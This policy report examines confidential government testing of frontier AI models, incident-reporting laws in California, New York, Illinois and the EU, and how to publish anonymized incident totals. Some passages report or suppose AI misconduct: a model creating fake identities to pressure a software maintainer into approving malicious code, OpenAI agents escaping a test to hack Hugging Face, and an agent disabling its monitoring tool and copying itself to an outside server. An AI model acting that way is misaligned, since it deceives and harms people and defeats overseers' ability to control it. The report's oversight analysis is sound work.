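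Once or twice a year, the agency should pick one lab's file at random, pretend that an intruder has copied it, and time how long staff take to identify the lab, find out who opened the file, and reach the right person at the lab in the middle of the night. The labs should take part, because the contact they named when they signed the agreement may have left. If the exercise involves model weights, it should include the officials who protect hospitals and power grids, who would have to act on a warning about a model they may never have heard of.

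## Testing a model without taking its weights

An agency that never receives a model's weights cannot lose them to a hacker. Evaluators can answer many questions without a copy of the weights, by sending the model prompts over a network or by working on the lab's own machines. Each arrangement leaves some questions unanswered and exposes different secrets.

### What labs already show governments

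CAISI has testing agreements with five US companies. OpenAI and Anthropic came first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the labs had not released. The agreements also cover testing after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Experts from several agencies give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

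NIST's announcement contains no confidentiality terms, such as which officials may see a lab's transcripts, how long CAISI keeps them, or whether the lab must agree before another agency receives them. The announcement also refers to classified settings. A model can run inside a classified network only if somebody installs its weights there, and NIST did not specify whether the government, a contractor or the lab controls the machine that holds them.

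The White House has published little more. In August 2026 it finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September 10 (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the president. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord carries no penalty for missing that date, and the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees it (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

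It has also become less clear whom CAISI reports to. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News (2026), *AP sources*, staff at the center, which the story called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. A lab that signed an agreement with the Commerce Department might not know whether its terms bind an official outside the department who hears the results in a meeting.

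**Britain.** The AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. The government set it up in 2023 without giving it the power to demand a model. If somebody requests its records, the institute can rely on two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, one for information received in confidence and one for commercial secrets. The first is stronger because the Act does not require officials to weigh it against the public interest in release, as it does for commercial secrets.

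Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when officials are investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

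Under Article 78, officials and their experts who use these powers must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. US law gives labs no such general promise of deletion, and its records rules more often require agencies to keep their files.

But Article 78 does not limit recipients to a fixed list. Officials may still warn one another of dangers, meet their duties under criminal law, and share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements. An overriding public interest can also defeat a claim of commercial secrecy under the EU's rules on public access to documents.

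### How one evaluator keeps labs' secrets

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It has described its precautions in far more detail than CAISI has. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which lab built it. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can read the model's output.

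New METR staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a prediction market. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because if they denied having access at four labs and declined to comment on a fifth, the listener would know that METR had access at the fifth. METR also logs and reviews each slip and near miss.

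These habits would cost a government agency very little. They would not keep out every intruder, and METR itself has had two security incidents. In 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. METR concluded in its *Updates* that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Six levels of access

If officials want to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network, how much they can learn depends on what the lab lets them use.

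**The public interface.** Once the model is on sale, officials can open an account and ask it for help, though by then attackers can use it too. If officials use ordinary accounts, the lab cannot give them special treatment, so they see what an attacker would see. But a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability to help, and an attacker may find a wording that the officials missed.

A pre-release interface lets officials send the same prompts a few weeks before launch, when the lab can still add a safeguard or postpone the release. The lab may keep adjusting the model until launch, so officials have to trust that it will release the version they tested.

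Testing a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which rarely refuses requests, gives officials a much better idea of what the model can do. Suppose the ordinary version completes 2 of 50 test attacks and the reduced-safeguard version completes 30. The danger then depends mostly on whether somebody can get around the safeguards, so officials should test those next. If both versions complete 2, the model probably lacks the skill, although better prompts or tools might still bring it out.

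**Internal records and staff.** The lab's training records may show that it trained the model on problems much like the test, which would make the scores misleading. Its engineers may remember an earlier version that did better. Outside testers with internal access can also check the lab's own defenses. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which they could not have found as customers.

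An evaluator who can work directly with the weights on the lab's machines does not have to rely on the lab's attempt to remove the safeguards. She can train the model on hacking problems herself and see how much it improves. She can study its internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test and behaves differently. She can also record a hash of the weights and later check whether the lab released the model she tested.

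An agency with its own copy of the model can do all of this testing without the lab watching, and can continue after the lab has withdrawn the model or gone out of business.

The secrets at risk also change with the level of access, and so do the precautions that suit them:

| Access | What could leak | Safeguard from statistics or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The agency's test questions | The lab needs none |
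| Pre-release interface | The model's existence, launch date and scores | The embargo that statistical agencies put on economic figures before publication |
| Reduced safeguards | Attack instructions, the prompts that produced them, and the password to the unguarded model | A secure room where staff check notes before they leave |
| Internal records and staff | Training methods, computing budgets and weaknesses the lab has not repaired | Reading on site, as resident bank examiners do, with a privilege that keeps the examiners' opinions out of lawsuits |
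| Weights on the lab's machines | The model's design, and the weights if a tester smuggles them out | The research data center, where outsiders run their programs next to the data and take away only results that an official has checked |
| Government-held copy | The whole model | None that would be enough |

The table lists types of access from shallow to deep, but deeper access is not always more harmful. An engineer's five-minute explanation of a training method to an examiner might help a rival more than a month's use of the pre-release interface. Officials should therefore start from the question they need to answer. If they want to know whether a model refuses a list of known attacks, they don't need to read the lab's training records.

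### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

A lab can limit outgoing data, the same defense that would slow a thief at the agency. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The evaluators need to take away far less. If they produce 50,000 transcripts of 10 kilobytes each, the total is 500 megabytes, which is one two-thousandth of the size of the weights. The lab could therefore limit the machines that hold the weights to sending out 1 gigabyte a day:

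| Material | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 1,000 days |
| Weights rounded to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 500 days |
| All 50,000 transcripts | 500 megabytes | 4 seconds | Half of one day's allowance |
| 200 transcripts that support the findings | 2 megabytes | Less than a tenth of a second | Almost none of one day's allowance |

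The second row covers a thief who shrinks the weights by storing them less precisely, which usually makes the model a little worse. Even then, the copying would take well over a year.

The limit has to cover all the traffic leaving those machines. If each account had its own allowance, a thief with ten accounts could copy the weights ten times faster. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the file out on a memory card, since one the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. To prevent that, the lab would need computers without ports for storage devices, like those in the research data centers.

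Transcripts easily fit under the limit, and they can also help a rival, which can train its own model to imitate another model's answers, a method known as distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small Meta model on about 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. In short exchanges, the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model.

An evaluation with 50,000 transcripts produces about 50,000 training examples. A frontier lab's model would learn less from them than a small, poorly trained model would. But the transcripts would be concentrated on whatever the evaluators were testing. If they were testing hacking with the safeguards turned off, the transcripts would be training data for hacking, with few refusals.

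Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by leaving the full set of transcripts at the lab. If 200 transcripts support the findings, the agency needs only those transcripts (2 megabytes), the scores, and a hash of the rest in case of a later dispute. The lab could then lower the limit on outgoing data from 1 gigabyte a day to 10 megabytes, at which rate copying the weights would take more than 270 years.

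No size limit will protect the lab's smallest secrets, because a description of how it trained the model might fit on one page, which an evaluator can memorize.

### Secrets on the government's side

Officials also need to keep some information from the lab. To test whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, government physicists might write a question containing a correct but classified detail and see whether the model can build on it. If they typed the question into the lab's interface, engineers without security clearances could read it in the lab's logs. If the lab later trained on those logs, a future model might repeat the detail to a customer.

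Officials have several ways around this:

- They can ask unclassified questions that call for similar skills. This is cheap, but they have to guess how well the answers predict the model's performance on the real ones.
- The lab can turn off its logs and let only cleared employees run the machines. Officials then depend on the lab's word and on its security.
- Somebody can install the model on a classified network. This protects the questions best, but it puts a copy of the weights beyond the lab's own walls.
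- Both sides can use a secure enclave, a part of a processor that decrypts data only while working on it. The lab encrypts its weights, the agency encrypts its questions, and neither can read the other's file. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and agree beforehand on what may come out.

CAISI's joint research with the non-profit OpenMined is on evaluations in which each side keeps its secrets from the other. The method would be most useful for tests with short answers, such as a score. It is less useful when a human expert has to read long transcripts and ask follow-up questions.

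If a model gives a dangerous answer to a classified question, the lab's engineers need to see the exchange to repair the safeguards, but the exchange is classified. Officials could look for an unclassified question that produces the same failure, or clear two or three of the engineers to read the original. Those engineers would take an oath to protect the government's secrets, similar to the Census Bureau oath that binds outsiders to protect firms' secrets.

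Officials who test a model should own their questions and any part of a finding that would reveal those questions. They should not own the fact that the model failed, although bank supervisors own their findings in full.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

The best recent test of deep access involved a private evaluator rather than a government. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they conducted about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

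In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding the research back. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

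Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival could use an account of what was slowing its research to decide where to invest. But readers cannot check the central estimate, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Experts who saw it might therefore have reached a different estimate.

Access to private documents still revealed uncertainty that the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of that report was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, and it described a speedup above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

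METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the early warning thresholds the company uses to decide when it needs stronger precautions. An evaluator who could read only the public report would have had little basis for that criticism.

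#### How independent was it?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners in large banks. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be accountable but could not publish everything, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers would have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any right to veto publication. It could demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design details, and METR could criticize the redactions publicly.

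The November assessment seems to have had looser terms, since METR said Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This may be because METR started that work two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank examiners. Gyges argued that METR was too small for the task, that it had social ties to lab employees, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Gyges wrote in September, so the events of the following weeks are a fair test of the argument.

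Partway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had no authority to insist on it. A bank could not cancel part of an examination in this way. METR has also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticizes redactions. In a pilot study earlier in the year, METR's need for good relations with companies influenced how it designed the exercise, including the offer of a "silent exit option", according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

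The evidence on independence is more mixed. One member of the METR team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also published two findings unwelcome to Anthropic on the same day. An evaluator merely protecting its access would probably have been gentler.

A government agency could keep the deep access and correct the weaknesses. The law could require a lab to complete any check it has agreed to, and the evaluator could write a full report for cleared officials and a redacted one for the public. An official, rather than the lab, should decide what to redact and when each redaction expires. Details of a bottleneck in a lab's research, for example, might be harmless after a year, once the lab and its rivals have moved past it.

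### Who would do the testing under the new proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went further and called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. By December, Congress had three serious bills before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

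| | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval that each advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

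Hashim and colleagues focus on testing and enforcement and do not discuss confidentiality, which depends largely on who does the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would be federal officials, so the Trade Secrets Act would apply to them. Their notes would also be government records, which anyone could request under FOIA. The draft's sponsors could protect those notes by adding a clause that meets FOIA's Exemption 3.

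The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use private verification organizations. FOIA generally does not cover papers that a private organization keeps for itself, but the Trade Secrets Act does not cover its employees, and a plaintiff could subpoena its files. Congress could require the staff to take an oath like the Census Bureau's, which would make them liable to the same penalties as officials.

Neither private bodies nor federal officials are clearly safer as testers. Private bodies could pay more and hire faster, while federal officials would be harder for a lab to dismiss. The two could be combined, with sworn private experts working under a government examiner who has the power to demand answers.

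The bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. A lab might have to give a state regulator some material that a federal secrecy clause protects, and each state has its own public records law. Congress could set a minimum level of confidentiality for shared documents without weakening the states' safety rules.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Until then, labs would share sensitive material under agreements whose confidentiality terms the public cannot judge.

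### The case for a government copy

One good argument for a government-held copy of a model is independence. When officials test a model on the lab's machines, the lab may be able to see their questions, slow their work or cut them off. It could also give them a slightly different version from the one its own staff use. Anthropic's decision to drop the check on computing power shows that even a cooperative lab can change its mind halfway through.

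A lab could also go bankrupt, lose its files in an attack, or delete an old model that investigators later need. After a serious accident, they would want to run the exact version that caused it, perhaps years after the lab stopped using it.

The hardest argument to dismiss for taking the weights is national defense. If a foreign government stole a model, defenders would need to study its capabilities immediately, without first negotiating with a company. A country that relied on AI to protect its power grid would also not want a private firm to be able to switch the AI off.

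The independence argument is a better reason for strong rights of access than for a copy of the weights. A statute could give examiners their own locked room at the lab, with computers that only they control, and fine the lab for any interruption. They could check that the model in that room has the same hash as the one on sale. Some doubt would remain because the lab would still own the building and could guess a lot from the electricity and computing time the examiners used. Bank examiners face the same problem, but their legal powers do much to make up for it.

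A copy would also create new dangers. A thief could use it without a data center, because one server with eight processors, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has room for the whole terabyte. The officials would also be responsible for whatever the model did during their tests. Bot Mutiny says Anthropic reported that, during a test by the British institute, its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

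A copy might also end up with people other than the testers. Officials who had a powerful model without safeguards would come under pressure to use it for surveillance or for attacks on foreign networks. In 1942 Congress opened the census files to other agencies for the war effort, and a working AI model would be far more tempting than census records. If the armed forces need a model, they should buy or rent a separate copy under a separate contract with its own rules. Defenders who need to study a stolen model could do most of the work at the lab, if the contract gave them the right to start within hours.

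The continuity argument is different, because a right of access doesn't help if the lab or its files no longer exist. A sealed copy would meet that need. The lab would encrypt the weights of each model it releases and split the key into three parts, one each for itself, the agency and a court-appointed custodian. Under a standard method called secret sharing, any two parts rebuild the key, and one part alone reveals nothing. If the lab disappeared, the agency and the custodian could open the file together. A hacker who broke into the agency would get the encrypted file and one part of the key, which isn't enough to open it.

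The statute should list the events that let the agency and the custodian open the file without the lab. These could include the lab closing, the lab losing its own copy, and a judge finding that the lab had obstructed an investigation. The agency should check the hash of every sealed file against the model on sale, and the keyholders should practice opening a dummy file once a year.

A sealed copy would not satisfy people who think officials must be able to test a model at any time without the lab's knowledge. Their case would be stronger if labs repeatedly blocked examiners who had clear legal rights, or if a lab supplied a false version for testing. It is weaker for models with published weights, which the government can download like anyone else.

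## Collecting incident reports and publishing what they show

Labs choose whether to give CAISI access to a model, but three states have passed laws that require them to report their worst accidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three keep the reports out of public records and require officials to send lawmakers an anonymized summary each year. But their reporting sections don't stop the state's lawyers or a plaintiff from using a report against the lab that wrote it. They also include no method for anonymizing a summary when the industry has only a handful of firms.

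### Who must report, and how fast

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must report any "critical safety incident" involving it. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
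2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves that term for a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped control.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
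4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If somebody is in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the lab was using the model internally. Members of the public can report through the same portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* presents as confidential. Officials must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public.

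New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by investigating slowly. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed, lists the same four kinds of incident as California.

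The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

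A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

A company that has signed the code must then update officials at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign, so it has only the vaguer duty in Article 55.

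| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Who may see it next | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any other government body | The same kinds of recipient as in California | Officials allowed under Article 78's confidentiality rules |
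| Yearly summary | From 2027 | From 2028 | By January 1, 2029 | None required |

The states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York and Illinois can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. In California and Illinois, smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty sections do not cover them.

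In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. This was the kind of accident that SB 53's supporters had feared, but the state decided that it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had asked for tougher wording in the law, which it once opposed. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

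The threshold also leaves out a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, even though a warning would be most useful at that point. The EU code would require a report of that theft within five days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

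### Where a report can go next

California's bill lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send an incident report to any recipient the bill lists, including the Legislature. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the lab's cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they may send the report despite those risks. The bill does not require recipients to keep the report secret or limit what they may do with it.

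The exemption from California's public records law does not apply to federal agencies. A federal agency that received a report would probably have to rely on the federal exemption for business information to withhold it, and that exemption may not cover an account of what happened to a user.

New York's RAISE Act addresses part of this problem by keeping a report exempt from the state's public records law after the office sends it to another government body. The exemption protects copies held by other New York agencies, but New York cannot bind federal agencies or other states. The act is looser than California's law in other ways. California's officials must consider the risks to the lab, while New York's office "may consider" them. New York's office must also consider sending each report to the state attorney general, who can sue the lab. Illinois goes further by sending the report to its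 attorney general and its emergency agency at the same time, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report.

Large developers must also summarize, usually every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California restricts these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and its list of permitted transfers does not mention them. New York lets its office pass them on.

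Federal rules could eventually replace some state reporting. Each state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but New York would still require a copy of the report at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defense contract could keep an incident from the state altogether.

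### Three bargains for one report

Suppose a lab discovers on a Monday that one of its agents disabled a monitoring tool and copied itself to an outside server. By Thursday it must explain to New York why this counts as a critical safety incident. If it relies on the fourth kind of incident, it has to write that its model deceived it and that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody at the lab fully understands the cause yet. Because a plaintiff's lawyer could read that sentence to a jury, the lab's lawyers will want the report to contain as little as possible.

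A statistical pledge would remove that fear, but officials could not use the report to make the lab shut down the copy. Bank-style supervision would let officials act at once. They could also punish the lab for what it had told them, and the privilege that protects bank examiners' opinions would not keep most of the facts from a court. Labs would still report because they had to, but they would volunteer less about causes.

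A third design bars the use of the lab's first report as evidence but does not protect the underlying facts. Officials could read the report and order the copy shut down the same day. A plaintiff could not quote the report in court but could still demand the server logs and question the engineers who were on duty.

| | Statistical pledge | Bank-style supervision | Shielded first report |
|---|---|---|---|
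| Can officials act on the report to stop the danger? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they use it as evidence to fine the lab? | No | Yes | No, but they can use logs and witnesses |
| Can a plaintiff use it in court? | No | Often, for the facts in it | No |
| Can a plaintiff get the logs from the lab? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Congress already keeps railroad accident reports out of damages suits. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report serious hacks to the cybersecurity agency CISA. Neither the reports nor drafts prepared solely for them can be used as evidence, but litigants can still obtain a company's ordinary records through discovery. If a company doesn't report and CISA has to subpoena the facts, officials may pass them to prosecutors and regulators, which gives companies a reason to report first.

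That act also generally forbids agencies from regulating a company based solely on its report. An AI law should omit this rule, because a regulator who learns from a report that a model has escaped must be able to order a repair.

Lawmakers would have to settle some details:

- **Leads.** The report may tell investigators where to look. If the shield covered everything they found as a result, a prosecutor would have to prove that each piece of evidence came from somewhere else. Congress gave Oliver North that kind of protection for his 1987 testimony about secret arms sales to Iran, and an appeals court set aside his convictions because trial witnesses might have drawn on it. The shield should cover only the report, although lawyers will then remain somewhat cautious.
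- **Lies.** A false report must be usable as evidence in a case about the falsehood. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
- **Later versions.** All three states let a lab amend its report. If the shield covered only the first version, the lab would have a reason never to correct it, so the shield should also cover amendments filed within, say, 30 days. After that the lab should file a factual account that anyone may use.
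- **The lab's own copy.** The shield should cover it too, or investigators will ask for that copy as they once did with census forms.

A state can only partly shield incident reports from use in court. Federal privilege law governs federal claims in federal court, so a judge hearing one could admit a report that California had shielded. Congress would have to pass a law to protect reports in all state and federal courts.

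Aviation offers some evidence that limited protection produces reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected accounts of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, removed the names and passed on the lessons. The aviation regulator does not use these reports for enforcement unless they involve an accident or a crime, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received roughly two million reports, but that total does not show what share of incidents get reported. A pilot who hopes to avoid a suspension also has a stronger personal motive to report than a lab's legal department does. Still, AI incident reporting should follow the same division, with protected reports for near misses and an ordinary investigation after a disaster.

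### Why a total of ten can be unsafe

Suppose five labs report 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0 incidents, and a state wants to publish only the total, 10. The lab with 2 incidents can subtract its own and learn that the other four reported a total of 8. It then knows that none of them reported more than 8, which is close to the highest count of 7.

Statistical agencies test business tables for this problem with the p-percent rule. The second-largest firm can make the best estimate of the largest firm's figure, because it can subtract the most. Its estimate is too high by exactly the amount that all the smaller firms reported. If that amount is less than p percent of the largest figure, the estimate is too close and the agency should not publish the total:

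total − largest − second-largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

In the example, subtracting the two largest labs' counts from the total leaves 10 − 7 − 2 = 1. If the agency sets p at 15, the limit is 15 percent of 7, or 1.05. The remaining 1 is below that, so the total is unsafe to publish. If p is 10, the limit is 0.7 and the total passes. Collecting more reports does not help if one lab still dominates. For example, lab counts of 70, 20, 10, 0 and 0 also fail when p is 15.

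Agencies usually keep p secret because a lab that knows it can estimate another lab's figure more closely. Suppose the fourth lab had also reported one incident. The total is then 11, and the smaller labs account for 2, so the total passes the test. The second lab subtracts its own 2 and gets 9. If it also knew that p was 15, it would know that the smaller labs had reported at least 15 percent as much as the largest. The largest could then have reported no more than 9 ÷ 1.15, or about 7.8. Since incidents come in whole numbers, the second lab would know that the largest had reported at most 7, which is the true figure.

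Three states will publish such totals, which makes confidentiality harder to protect. If California counted 10 incidents and Illinois counted 9 in the same year, readers would know that somebody had reported an incident in one state and not the other. The state laws require "anonymized and aggregated information" and forbid including trade secrets or security details, but they set no numerical test and don't require states to compare their totals with other states' before publishing.

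### Five ways to publish less

Call the labs A to E, in order of size. The agency can protect A's figure in several ways:

| Remedy | What readers see | What lab B can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two categories | 17 incidents of both kinds | A had at most 12 of both kinds (true figure: 8) |
| Publish a range | 6 to 15 incidents | A had at most 13 |
| Wait two years | 10 incidents, two years ago | A had at most 8, two years ago |
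| Withhold the total | Nothing | Nothing |
| Add random noise of up to 3 either way | 12 incidents, give or take 3 | A had at most 13 |
| Name A with its consent | A had 7, the others 3 | A's exact figure |

The first two rows are both forms of coarsening, which means publishing less detail. In the merged example, the second kind of incident adds 1, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the labs' figures, making them 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0. The three smaller labs now account for 4 incidents, well above the limit of 1.2. However, readers can't see which kind of incident is growing. The agency also can't publish the second kind's total separately, because readers could subtract it from 17 to get the first kind's total of 10.

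Delaying publication doesn't stop readers from calculating a lab's figures from the published totals, but it reduces the harm, because the lab will probably have replaced the model by then. Delay works better for commercially embarrassing information than for a security hole that is still open, and it leaves lawmakers without current figures.

Withholding a figure has a similar problem to merging. If the table also gave a grand total, readers could work out the missing figure by subtraction, so the agency would have to withhold a second one. With only five labs, much of the table might be left blank.

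Adding noise to a published total works well when thousands of firms respond, because a small random change barely affects a large total. With five labs, the noise has to be large enough to hide one lab's whole contribution, so the published figure could fall from 12 one year to 9 the next even if the true figure had not changed.

When one lab consents to having its count published, readers also learn something about the labs that have not consented. Once they know that Lab A had 7 incidents, they know that the other four had 3 between them. Lab C can subtract its own incident and learn that Lab B had at most 2, which is B's actual count. If the agency names one lab, it may then have to get consent from the next one, and so on down the list.

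For counts like these, a range over a merged category is probably the best default, since it keeps most of the information lawmakers need and does not hide uncertainty. But California's threshold is so high that its first summary may cover only one incident or none, and no method can make a single widely reported accident anonymous.

### Who chooses the method

An agency that promises to keep firms' data confidential might not get to choose the method. On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any new statistical product. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression, or withholding figures, only as a last resort. It took effect the same day, without public comment. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing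 Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objected that it overrode the statistical agencies' own technical judgment.

The order lists accurate and objective information as a primary objective and says noise is inconsistent with department policy, but it does not explain why noise is worse than rounding. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that the order gave no reason for the change. The Census Bureau gave one in August. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that random changes, including those the Bureau used after the 2020 census, had led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. It also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers more than the random additions that the order describes.

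Critics argue that the order takes away tools without removing the problem they solved. Dwork (2026) wrote in *An American privacy emergency*, co-signed by other leading researchers in the field, that the order sends the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s and will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the noise method used for the 2020 census let the Bureau measure the risk of disclosure and publish more detailed tables.

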